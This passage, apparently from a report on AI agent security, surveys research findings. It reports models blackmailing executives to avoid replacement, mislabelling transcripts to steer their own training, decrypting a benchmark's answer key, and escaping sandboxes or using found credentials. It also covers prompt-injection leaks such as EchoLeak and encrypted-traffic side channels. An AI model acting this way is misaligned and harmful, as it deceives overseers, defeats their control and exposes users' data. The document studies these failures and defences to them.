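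The high figures probably overstate the danger to someone who takes care to stay anonymous. People who link a forum account to their professional profile may write more freely about their work than people who are trying to hide their identity. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the low rate of wrong guesses should carry over to anonymous users better than the recall. For ethical reasons, they did not test the system on truly pseudonymous forum accounts.

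The researchers tested the agent on partly redacted transcripts, published by Anthropic, of interviews with scientists about their use of AI. For the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, the agent proposed 11 names. The researchers judged nine of them to be right, though nobody could confirm the matches for certain. The result is more worrying than its size suggests because Anthropic had tried to protect these people's identities.

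All this required only reading and comparing public pages. Lermen and colleagues point out that differential privacy and similar frameworks were designed for structured databases and do not account for such attacks. They suggest that websites limit bulk access to users' posts, but doubt that AI companies can reliably block misuse, because each part of the work looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking.

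Correctly matching an account to a person can give someone leverage over that person, and a wrong match can harm someone unconnected to the account. At 90% precision, one name in ten is wrong. That error rate may be acceptable for a marketing company but unacceptable for an employer trying to find out who wrote a complaint.

### What encrypted chatbot traffic revealed

The observer in all these cases could read the text, but an observer can learn something about a conversation even when it is encrypted. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) of Microsoft recorded the encrypted traffic between a user and 28 commercial language models and trained software to recognise the topic of the user's question from the sizes and timing of the messages.

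The signal exists because most chatbot services send each token, a small piece of text, as soon as the model produces it, so that the user can start reading. Even when it works as intended, the usual encryption hides the content of each piece but not its length, because it adds a constant amount to the length of the original. An internet provider, a government or someone on the same Wi-Fi network can therefore see a pattern of lengths and delays that depends on the answer.

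McDonald and Bar Or chose the legality of money laundering as their test topic. They sent each model 100 differently worded questions about it, many times over, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They kept 20 of the wordings out of the training data to check that the classifiers had learned the topic rather than particular sentences. Their score combines precision and recall across all decision thresholds, with 100% being perfect. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97%. The lowest score was 71.2%, for one of Amazon's Nova models.

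They also estimated what would happen if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned the topic, which is closer to what a government watching a whole network would face. For 17 models, they projected that an observer could identify a fifth of the target conversations without any false alarms.

This projection is more precise than the data allow. Even if a classifier had made no mistakes on all 11,716 unrelated questions, its true error rate could plausibly be one in 5,000. It would then raise about two false alarms in every 10,000 conversations and make at most one correct detection. *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft's announcement of the findings, also cautions that the precision figures are projections. However, the attack kept improving with more training data on the one model studied further, and a real observer could watch the same person over many conversations.

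McDonald and Bar Or began notifying the 28 providers in June 2025 and published their findings in November. OpenAI and xAI introduced protections in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other companies declined to act, and several never replied. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reported no indication that anyone had used the attack outside research.

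OpenAI and Microsoft added random text of varying length to each piece of an answer. McDonald and Bar Or tested this defence and two others on versions of GPT-4o mini, which was unusually hard to protect.

| Defence | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Adding random text to each message | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Inserting dummy messages at random intervals | 98.1% | 93.3% |

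These seemingly small reductions can matter a great deal when the topic is rare. One model that scored 93.4% in the main experiment had a projected precision of only 2.3% if the observer wanted to catch a tenth of the target conversations, so nearly every alarm would be false. Microsoft therefore considers its own fix sufficient for practical purposes. None of the defences removed the signal entirely, and each has drawbacks. Sending tokens in groups makes answers appear less smoothly, and the dummy messages typically doubled or tripled the traffic.

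### Whether agents use side channels themselves

In *Whisper Leak*, people observe an AI system. The same is true of the four attacks from 2024 that McDonald and Bar Or build on, which used signals such as the length of individual tokens or the total time an answer took. Most research on side channels in AI follows this pattern. It shows that the signals exist and that software can learn to read them, but it does not test whether an agent would look for them without instructions.

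An agent's position also limits which side channels it can use. An agent that works through a web tool sees only its own requests and the replies, so it could not copy the Microsoft experiment without first getting access to other people's network traffic. It might be able to time the replies, though. One of the 2024 attacks, which people also designed and ran, needed little more than that, because some AI services answer faster when they can reuse work from another user's similar question.

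The agent on DSEWiki that calculated when another agent's container had shut down came closer. It inferred a hidden event from timing, apparently without being told to. But the other agent had itself left the timing record, perhaps for someone to read, so the episode is more like reading a deliberate signal than an accidental leak.

### The agent that identified its own test

There is better evidence of agents gaining an advantage by ordinary inference. In early 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions with answers that are hard to find on the web. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* reports that on two questions the model worked out that it was taking a test, identified which one, and recovered the answer key.

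Nobody had told the model that it was being tested. In one case, it used about 30 million tokens searching in twelve languages, with hundreds of failures, before it began to consider why the question was so hard. According to Anthropic, the question's "extremely specific nature" made the model suspect that someone had contrived it. It then compared the question with known benchmarks, ruling out one after checking 122 of its sample questions, until it reached BrowseComp.

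The benchmark's creators had encrypted the answers but left the password in their public code. The model found the password, wrote a program to decrypt the file, and located another copy of the file when its web tool could not open the original. On one question it checked the decrypted answer with a normal search before submitting it, and on the other it submitted the answer directly.

The model got most of what it needed by reading, because the style of the question, the published descriptions of benchmarks and the password were all open to anyone. But it also needed to run a program, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) confirms that the agents doing the research could do so. With search alone, it could have identified the test and found the password, but using them would have been much harder.

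The model tried the same approach on 16 other questions and failed because it met a login barrier or a file it could not read. In four cases, according to The Decoder, the model searched for the benchmark instead of the answer and never gave a usable reply. It was right each time to suspect that the question came from a test, but acting on that suspicion was usually a waste of effort.

Anthropic found 11 questions that the model had solved in unintended ways when several copies worked together. These seem to include questions with answers leaked online as well as those with decrypted answers. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the 11 questions, and the model got eight right. This lowered the overall score only slightly, from 86.81% to 86.57%.

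Anthropic did not consider the behaviour an alignment failure, because nobody had restricted how the model could search. That describes the rules fairly, but a person sitting an exam would know not to use the answer key even without a written rule. The company did consider it a warning that the model went so far to finish a task, and 18 separate attempts at the same strategy are too many to dismiss as chance. As with the impossible tasks in ExploitGym, the model began to investigate its surroundings after the intended route had failed.

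## What an agent's requests and answers can carry out

Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking, but this could affect its score only because it could submit an answer. The answer was its outward channel, a route by which information leaves an agent. Agents without write permission usually have two such channels: the requests they send to websites and other services, and the answers they give to users. A request can carry private data to a stranger, and an answer can lead a person to do something the agent has no permission to do.

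### How fetching a page can leak data

A server that receives a web request can read the full text of the address. If an agent includes a customer's name in an address on a stranger's site, the site's owner learns the name, even if no such page exists. Unlike the GET requests that edited wikis, this kind of request doesn't have to change anything on the server, so it can follow the convention for safe methods and still disclose private information.

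Such a request supplies the last part of the lethal trifecta: private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns that an attacker can easily trick an agent with all three into sending out the private data. The trick works, he explains, because a language model receives its user's request and the documents it reads as one sequence of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from those it should ignore.

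An agent can meet all three conditions with only reading tools. Suppose an assistant can search its user's email and fetch web pages. The mailbox contains private data, anyone can put text into it by sending a message, and the web tool can send requests to any site. An administrator who reviewed the tools one at a time could reasonably mark both as read-only. Even without a web tool, an assistant may be able to leak data through images or links in its answers, because the user's software contacts another server to load an image or open a link.

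Attackers can keep trying to get planted instructions past a filter, so Willison considers even a 99% success rate a failing grade. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who made 100 attempts against such a filter would have a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Willison recommends removing one of the three conditions instead, and thinks the outward channel is usually the easiest to restrict.

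### EchoLeak and similar leaks

The best-known leak of this kind is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), which Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe as a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. This assistant can read the emails and files available to its user, but it could not send email on its own. In January 2025, the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could still use it to extract confidential data by emailing an employee.

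Several weaknesses combined to cause this. Copilot processed text from outside senders together with internal documents, so an outsider's email could influence how it answered a later question from the employee. Microsoft's filters missed both the planted instruction and the outgoing address. The program that displayed Copilot's answers loaded images automatically and allowed requests to a Microsoft service that would forward them to other sites. As a result, confidential details could leave the company in an image's address as soon as the answer appeared, without the employee clicking anything.

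Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the public announcement in June, and reported no known attacks on customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection extracting data from an AI product in real use. That is debatable, because Willison lists similar findings about ChatGPT and other products going back to April 2023, and EchoLeak was also a demonstration by researchers.

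A related flaw called ShadowLeak affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when users connected it to Gmail. The request that leaked the data came from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its own computers and networks might not have detected the leak. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025.

### A leak through permitted links

After such cases, developers restricted which addresses an agent may request. Anthropic let Claude's web tool open only addresses that the user had typed or that Claude's search tool had returned. This kept Claude from building an address out of private data, and the software enforced it with a fixed rule rather than relying on the model's judgment.

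In July 2026 Willison described a gap that Ayush Paul had found in the rule. Claude could also follow links on pages it had already fetched. The page's author supplied all the addresses, but a site's owner could learn something from which ones Claude chose to follow. Paul built a test site that got Claude to reveal its user's name, home city and employer, which Claude remembered from earlier conversations. Anthropic closed the gap by stopping the tool from following links in fetched pages. It said it had already identified the problem internally, and did not pay Paul a reward.

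This resembles Lampson's example of a program that encodes a few bits in the amount it bills. Each request was legitimate on its own, but the pattern of requests carried the information. To prevent such leaks, a developer has to restrict the agent's choices as well as the text of its requests.

Lists of approved sites can also fail simply because outsiders can collect what an agent sends to an approved domain. In January 2026, researchers at Prompt Armor showed that Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could upload a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account because Anthropic's own domain was on the approved list. Salesforce had earlier left an expired domain on its list, and researchers registered it and received the data sent there.

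In June 2026 OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that limits outgoing requests more strictly. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said it was not meant for everyone and reduced functionality somewhat. Willison welcomed the setting but inferred from it that ChatGPT's defaults do not reliably stop a determined attacker. Lockdown Mode also doesn't prevent planted text from making an answer wrong, and a user who believes the answer may act on it.

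### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the lethal trifecta into a rule for developers. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

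Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it covers changes, such as deleting a database, as well as communication. If a task needs all three properties, the agent should not work autonomously. A person must approve its actions, or the developer must use another reliable check.

Meta's example is an assistant that manages a user's inbox. A developer could let it read messages only from trusted senders, keep real private data away from it, or have the user approve each draft to an unfamiliar recipient. Any one of these would stop a spam email from making the assistant forward the user's private messages to an attacker.

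An agent that can read private files and fetch any web page has all three properties, even if its tools are labelled read-only. Meta's hypothetical travel assistant follows the rule by asking the user to confirm bookings and by visiting only addresses returned by trusted sources, never ones it constructed itself. Claude's web tool had a similar restriction when Paul found the gap, so a developer can follow the rule in principle and still get a detail wrong.

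### Whether useful assistants can do without one property

The main objection is that people want assistants with all three properties. Schneier, in *Abusing Notion's AI Agent for Data Theft*, calls the combination "basically the point of AI agents". An assistant that answers email has to read messages from strangers, know about its user's affairs, and send replies. Meta acknowledges that some popular uses will be hard to fit into the rule, including agents that work in the background, whose purpose would be defeated if they had to stop and ask a person.

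The simplest reply to this objection is to have a person approve the agent's actions, but people are poor at catching dangerous ones. Willison reports an Anthropic study in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Claude Code's "auto mode", which checks actions automatically instead of asking the user, would have blocked 89% of these commands. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions in most of its plans.

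Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test auto mode against planted instructions. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. This is a large improvement on the systems that Willison and Schneier wrote about in 2025. But the attempts came from only 72 scenarios, so they were not independent, and even if they had been, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.4%. An attacker who studies the defence may also find something the testers did not try. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and still prefers to run agents where they cannot reach data or tools that could do harm.

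Another response is to separate the part of a system that reads untrusted text from the part that acts. Reddy and Gujral suggest marking outside text and instructing the model to treat it as having no authority. This is easy to add, but the same model still reads everything and may ignore the marking. In a stricter design, one model with no tools reads the outside text and returns only a limited result, such as a date or a choice from a list. A second model decides what to do with that result without seeing the original text. Planted text can still make the result wrong, but any instructions in it don't reach the second model.

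Meta also describes an agent that starts with internet access and no private data, then permanently loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal files. This arrangement suits a task like gathering public research and comparing it with a company's plans, but not a conversation with an unknown correspondent, in which each reply depends on both the latest message and private records.

### Leverage in company email

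The agents in these leaks were following an attacker's planted instructions. An agent might also use private information for its own purposes, by threatening someone with it. Anthropic tested for this in experiments it published in June 2025 as *Agentic Misalignment*.

Anthropic gave each of 16 models the job of overseeing email at a fictional company, with access to all the messages. By reading them, the model learned that the company was about to replace it and that the executive responsible was having an affair. In some versions of the study, the instructions also gave the model a goal, such as serving American interests, that its replacement would not share. NDTV reported that the models could also send emails on their own.

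Many of the models threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the replacement. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) and *Agentic Misalignment* (Willison) give the rates for the main experiment, which ran each model 100 times. *Anthropic's Study Finds Most Leading AI Models Will Resort to Blackmail*, from the aggregator Particle.news, gives the rates for adapted versions.

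| Model | Share of runs with blackmail | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | Main |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | Main |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | Main |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | Main |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | Main |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | Main |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 12% | Adapted |
| o3 | 9% | Adapted |
| o4-mini | 1% | Adapted |

The adapted tests are not directly comparable with the main one, but the high rates across models from several developers show that the behaviour was not unique to Anthropic's training.

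In this experiment, the model found the material for its threat by reading email and delivered the threat by sending email. A model that could only read the mailbox would still have learned about the affair but could not have contacted the executive. If the executive had been the person consulting it, however, the model could have made the threat in an ordinary answer.

### What the blackmail rates mean

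Anthropic's researchers wrote that they had deliberately "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", and that real deployments usually offer better alternatives. They also suggested a "Chekhov's gun" effect, named after the principle that a gun shown early in a play should later go off. The emails contained little besides the replacement and the affair, so a model might have assumed it was supposed to use both. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such behaviour in real use.

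Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, mention the blackmail scenario in a wider critique of research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend. They compare this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, which relied on striking anecdotes and lacked proper controls. They ask researchers to use control conditions and to avoid describing models in human terms without good reason. They distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do. The blackmail experiment is much stronger evidence that models could recognise and use leverage than of how often they would do so at a real company.

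Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team as saying that the point of the experiment was to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people". This aim helps explain why the researchers chose such a dramatic scenario, though it doesn't make the results false.

Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far more often in runs where its written reasoning described the situation as real. This is only a correlation, but it counts against the idea that the models misbehaved mainly because they thought the scenario was an obvious test. If that were the reason, the opposite pattern would have been more likely.

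### Blackmail in newer models

Newer Claude models rarely or never blackmail anyone in the original test. According to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*, Anthropic reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had received a perfect score.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated what had gone wrong. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats without tool use. The researchers think that when Claude worked as an agent, it fell back on what it had learned from internet text, including science fiction about disloyal machines. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a related test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

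They then tried several kinds of further training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured its misbehaviour across three scenarios that included blackmail. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining a similar temptation reduced the rate only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller and different set of examples, in which the AI gave careful advice to a user facing a dilemma, worked at least as well. This suggests that the models had learned something more general than avoiding blackmail in a familiar scenario.

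The improvement is real, but the scores may overstate it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained on scenarios much like the test, and Kutasov and colleagues found that it still misbehaved far more often than its successors in unfamiliar situations. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when Anthropic researchers suppressed internal signs that it recognised a test. Some of its good behaviour therefore seems to have depended on recognising that it was being tested.

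By then, an agent had pressured a person in a real incident. A volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected a code contribution from an autonomous agent built with OpenClaw. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. As in the blackmail experiment, the agent needed permission to publish as well as information about its target.

### When a person takes the forbidden step

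An agent that cannot send something itself may be able to get a person to send it. Lynch and colleagues describe a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.5 worked as an assistant called Atlas on a fictional safety team at Anthropic. Atlas could exchange messages with colleagues and could read a channel the company shared with researchers at other labs, but could not post there.

Atlas found evidence that the company was about to publish a misleading safety result. It raised the matter with the staff responsible and then with the company's leaders, who told it to drop the issue. After the release, Atlas tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message. It then turned to Jenny, a junior researcher who was worried about the result but afraid of losing her job.

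Atlas gave Jenny a link to evidence she would not have found on her own and told her that a human could post in the shared channel. It also warned her about the risks and said it would not ask her to become a whistleblower. When she asked for help with the wording, it drafted a question that looked like routine scientific curiosity. She posted it, and researchers elsewhere asked the company to repeat the evaluation.

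An AI model played Jenny and the other employees, so the simulation doesn't show that a real employee would have done the same. Jenny also contacted Atlas several times on her own initiative, and some people would consider the disclosure justified. But the simulation does show a limit of access controls, because the restriction on posting worked as its designers intended and the information still reached the channel through someone who had permission to post.

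This kind of influence is hard to measure because each message may be reasonable on its own, and the concern comes from the whole sequence. Lynch and colleagues ran a version of the scenario 20 times with each of 13 models and counted only cases in which the model itself sent confidential information outside without authorisation. They found 9 in 260 runs. The count leaves out cases like Jenny's because the researchers had no reliable automated way to identify coaching.

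The person using the agent may also want leverage over someone else. In another of their simulations, Gemini 3.1 Pro found a confidential personnel file to help a user blackmail a fellow board member over a vote. Removing the model's permission to send email would not have prevented this, because the model only searched and read, and the user could make the threat.

### Systems that only answer questions

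Long before companies deployed AI agents, researchers debated whether a system that only answers questions would be safe. *Thinking inside the box*, a 2012 paper by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, examines an "Oracle AI", which "does not act in the world except by answering questions". They conclude that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

The argument for oracles is that their answers have no effect until a person acts on them. That person can check the answer, ask someone else, or do nothing. An agent that sends payments can empty an account in seconds, but if it can only recommend payments, someone else has to make them.

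This protection weakens when people can't judge the answers or stop trying to. A doctor may be able to check a suggested diagnosis, but an engineer who asks for a design beyond anyone's understanding has to trust it or reject it. A system can achieve much of what it could by acting directly if people usually follow its advice. This is why the definition of an oracle treats answering as an exception to not acting, and why the safety of the arrangement depends on how the system selects its answers.

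Lynch and colleagues provide evidence that current models sometimes choose answers for their consequences. They showed models 18 transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an operator's instruction, and asked whether that model had complied. The correct label was always "non-compliant". The judging models had no tools and could only reply.

In one version of the prompt, the models read that developers would use transcripts labelled "non-compliant" to train future models not to refuse in this way. Claude Mythos Preview then gave the wrong label in 85.6% of its replies. In the other version, the models read that developers would train against the behaviour labelled "compliant", and its error rate fell to 16.7%. Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3%. The transcripts and the correct label were the same in both versions, so the difference came from what the models had read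 about how the label would be used.

The transcripts concerned mass surveillance and experiments meant to distress AI systems, and the researchers chose them because Claude models often object to such work. GPT-5.5 mislabelled 11.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 1.1%, but other topics might have affected those models more. A stricter definition of compliance reduced Mythos Preview's rate to 6.7%, mostly because the model often declined to give either label. Several Claude models gave some wrong labels even when the prompt explicitly allowed them to decline. A developer who relied on these labels would have trained a different model, although the judging model had permission only to answer.

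### The Scientist AI proposal

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes to deal with this by building a system that has no goals its answers could serve. The system, called Scientist AI, would have two parts. One would generate theories that explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to estimate the probability that a statement is true. Both would keep track of uncertainty, so the system would not present one theory as certain when several fit the evidence.

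The main difference from today's agents is the training. An agent learns which actions earn a reward, so it may learn to influence whatever determines the reward. Bengio and colleagues want a fixed training objective that does not depend on interaction with the world and whose single best solution is the correct probabilities. More computing power should bring the system closer to that solution. They cite evidence that some present systems instead become more prone to deception as they grow.

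The Scientist AI is intended for use in scientific research and as a guardrail for other AI systems. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action will cause harm, and other software would block the action if that probability exceeded a limit. People could then use the agent without having to trust it completely.

The proposal is a research plan, and it would have to work at a scale where nobody can compute the ideal probabilities exactly. Bengio and colleagues take seriously the risk that goals might still emerge during training, and propose several measures against it. If these measures succeed, a Scientist AI would have no reason to mislabel a transcript to protect future models. Its honest answers would still affect people, and a user with bad intentions could ask which of several plans was most likely to work. Decision theorists have ways to calculate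 how much such advice is worth to the person who receives it.

### Predictions that change what they predict

An honest forecaster faces another difficulty, because a forecast can affect the event it describes. Perdomo and colleagues named this performative prediction in 2020, but the problem is much older. According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any influential economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. Three scholars later replied that forecasters can take a forecast's effect into account when making it.

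In their argument, *p* is the published probability of an event, and *f*(*p*) is the actual probability once people have reacted to the forecast. The forecast is accurate if *p* = *f*(*p*). At least one accurate forecast always exists if *f* is continuous, meaning that small changes in the forecast don't cause sudden jumps in the actual probability. This is because *f*(0) can't be below 0 and *f*(1) can't be above 1, so a continuous *f*(*p*) must equal *p* for at least one value of *p* from 0 to 1.

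The same reasoning works for quantities. Suppose that 10,000 cars would cross a bridge one morning if nobody published a forecast, and that every two cars in a published forecast persuade one driver to stay away. A forecast of 10,000 would then reduce the traffic to 5,000. The only forecast that would come true is about 6,667.

A more serious problem arises when several forecasts would be accurate. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if its customers read a forecast of 5%, but a 90% chance if they read a forecast of 90%, because they would rush to withdraw their money. Either forecast would be correct once published. A system that selects forecasts only for accuracy could publish either one, yet its choice largely determines whether the bank survives.

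Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that social events can always be predicted accurately and efficiently, no matter how the predictions influence them, but also showed that such predictions are often undesirable. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out that accuracy can even be the wrong aim. For example, a warning that a patient is likely to develop a condition does the most good when it leads to treatment that prevents the condition, which makes the warning false.

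Training can make the problem worse. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a cycle in which developers fit a model to data, people respond to its predictions, and their responses change the data. Developers who then retrain the model on the new data and reward it for accuracy may end up favouring forecasts that make people more predictable. Bengio and colleagues try to avoid this by keeping the training objective separate from the system's effects on the world.

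They also suggest asking the Scientist AI what would happen if it did not exist or could not affect events. This question removes any advantage in steering the outcome. It works well for the bank, where the system would report the risk as it stood before anyone read a forecast. It works less well for the bridge, where the answer would be 10,000 cars, which is correct for a morning without a forecast but wrong by half if drivers hear the forecast.

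As a further safeguard, a second copy of the system could withhold answers that would have unacceptable effects, such as influencing an election. But a refusal can also reveal information. If the system normally answers questions about banks but declines to discuss one of them, customers may infer that the bank is in trouble.

Ordinary assistants with read-only access cause smaller versions of the same problem. If an employee pays whichever supplier the assistant names, the assistant might name the wrong one by mistake or because someone planted text in an invoice. Blocking the assistant's web requests would not catch either error. The company would need to check the payment, for example by comparing the account number with one it had already confirmed through another channel.

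## How often agents use access they come across

The agents at PocketOS and Hugging Face used something they had read to gain access that nobody meant them to have. Neither incident shows how often this happens, because investigators study what went wrong and rarely count the tasks where nothing went wrong. During 2026, developers and outside researchers published figures ranging from less than 0.01% to 39%. Much of that range comes from differences in what they counted.

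### Finding access, looking for it and using it

Reports of agents exceeding their permissions often run together three quantities:

- Ability is whether an agent can find extra access, such as a working password or a gap in its sandbox, when it tries.
- Search is whether it looks for such access when nobody has asked it to.
- Use is whether it takes advantage of the access it has found.

The PocketOS agent went looking for a token, found one, and used it. An assistant summarising a chat could come across a password without searching for one, and could still use it.

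Some tests measure only ability. UK AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* introduces a benchmark for whether agents can break out of their isolated environments, but an agent with a high score might never try to break out during ordinary work.

A model can be more capable than an earlier one and still use the access it finds less often. Anthropic calls Claude Mythos 5.2 its most capable model for cybersecurity engineering. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published software vulnerabilities, against 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. Yet in Anthropic's tests it used access outside its sandbox much less often than Mythos 5, an earlier model in the same line.

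### What Anthropic's system cards report

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests published in early 2026, describes the model using credentials it had not been given. The description does not establish how often this happened.

Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview followed in April. A wiki summary of the card, *claude mythos preview*, describes early versions of the model searching aggressively for credentials, and in some cases reading credentials for messaging services and for systems that store source code. Another summary, *Overview*, adds that Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and found signs of concealment during such episodes. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment check before letting the model into its internal agent tools.

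The card for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives a rate from monitoring rather than a test. Anthropic found certain unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single model outputs). It describes the actions as "aimed at completing the user's task rather than pursuing any independent goal".

A rate per completion looks lower than a rate per task. If an agent produces 100 completions during a task, and no task contains more than one unwanted action, unwanted actions in just under 0.01% of completions would affect almost 1% of tasks. The figure also leaves out any unwanted actions the monitoring missed. In a separate incident, an outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its sandbox to read files outside it without permission. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

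In September 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* described the new model as much less likely than recent ones to "act outside the boundaries it's been given". By then, the company had added impossible tasks to its alignment tests, as well as scenarios modelled on real incidents. The impossible tasks are a useful addition because most of the trouble in ExploitGym began with such tasks.

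### Tests in deliberately weakened sandboxes

To compare models fairly, researchers need to give each the same opportunities to misbehave. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes Siren, an Anthropic test that does this. Siren gives a model a routine task inside a sandbox with a deliberate weakness, and places something outside the sandbox that would help with the task.

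*Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) describes 26 weakened sandboxes, baited with a credential, a file or a service resembling the internet. Nobody tells the model that it may leave. Some scenarios add pressure, such as a deadline or a warning about the cost of failure. Combining these elements produced more than 1,700 fixed scenarios, and Anthropic ran them on six models without the safeguards in its released products. Many of the scenarios put a model in roughly the position of the PocketOS agent.

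*Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site DoNews, explains that Anthropic's Siren honeypot system distinguishes three kinds of behaviour. A model may try to reach outside the sandbox, use what it finds there, or use it without any reasonable justification, which Anthropic calls misaligned use. The newest models reached outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but their rate of misaligned use was 0.6% to 1.6%. Between about 2% and 8% of their attempts therefore ended in misaligned use.

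According to Faisal, the figures that news reports quoted when Mythos 5.2 came out are from a separate escape evaluation of more than 1,800 scenarios, which measured how often models used material from outside the sandbox.

| Model | Misaligned use in Siren | Use of outside material in the separate evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 25.8% | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 12.7% | – |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 0.6–1.6% | 5.1% |
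| Opus 5.5 | 0.6–1.6% | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 0.6–1.6% | 3.1% |

The gap between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 in the last column is about four scenarios, too few to rank one above the other. The gap between either of them and Mythos 5 is far too large to be chance, and it appears in both tests. Anthropic has not fully established what caused the improvement. According to 杨, its researchers think training on examples and exercises with explicit boundaries probably helped.

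Siren is less informative about unprompted search, because some of its scenarios tell the model to search thoroughly and report what it checked. A model that looks outside the sandbox after such an instruction may be interpreting it too broadly. Removing that text, or text that gave the model broad authority over its machine, lowered the rate of looking outside the sandbox by 23 to 26 percentage points in five of the six models. Removing the deadlines and cost warnings that put pressure on the model changed the rate by at most 6 points. In these tests, models looked outside the sandbox mainly when their instructions could be read as encouraging it.

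### Tests by outside researchers

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of a test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the test, a hacking challenge in which the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately turned on internet access, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In one case, it used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

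Nine runs out of 43 is 21%, but with so few runs the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. AISI had also asked the model to break into something, so the result is evidence of how often an agent already attacking goes beyond its target, which is a poor guide to how often an office assistant starts attacking.

Irregular, an AI security company that works with OpenAI and Anthropic, tested agents on work closer to the office assistant's. In *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, its researchers put agents in a simulated company network and gave them routine tasks, such as researching documents, helping with writing and maintaining backups. Nobody asked the agents to attack anything, and nobody planted hostile instructions. In the scenarios tested, agents still looked for vulnerabilities, gained extra privileges, disabled security tools and moved data out of the network.

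The Irish Examiner's *‘Exploit every vulnerability’* reports that agents asked to write LinkedIn posts from material in a company database got around security systems and published password information, which had nothing to do with the request. An employer would probably consider the assignment low-risk, since it involves looking things up and drafting text.

Irregular's tests show that an agent can both search for access and use it without an attacker's help. They do not measure how common this is, because the scenarios are not a representative sample of companies' tasks. Irregular attributes the behaviour to standard tools, the models' knowledge of cybersecurity and "common prompt patterns". The explanation about prompts fits the Siren results, in which the wording of the instructions changed how often models looked outside.

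*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an academic study of six agents that ran for two weeks with email accounts, persistent memory and full use of their own virtual machines. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail.

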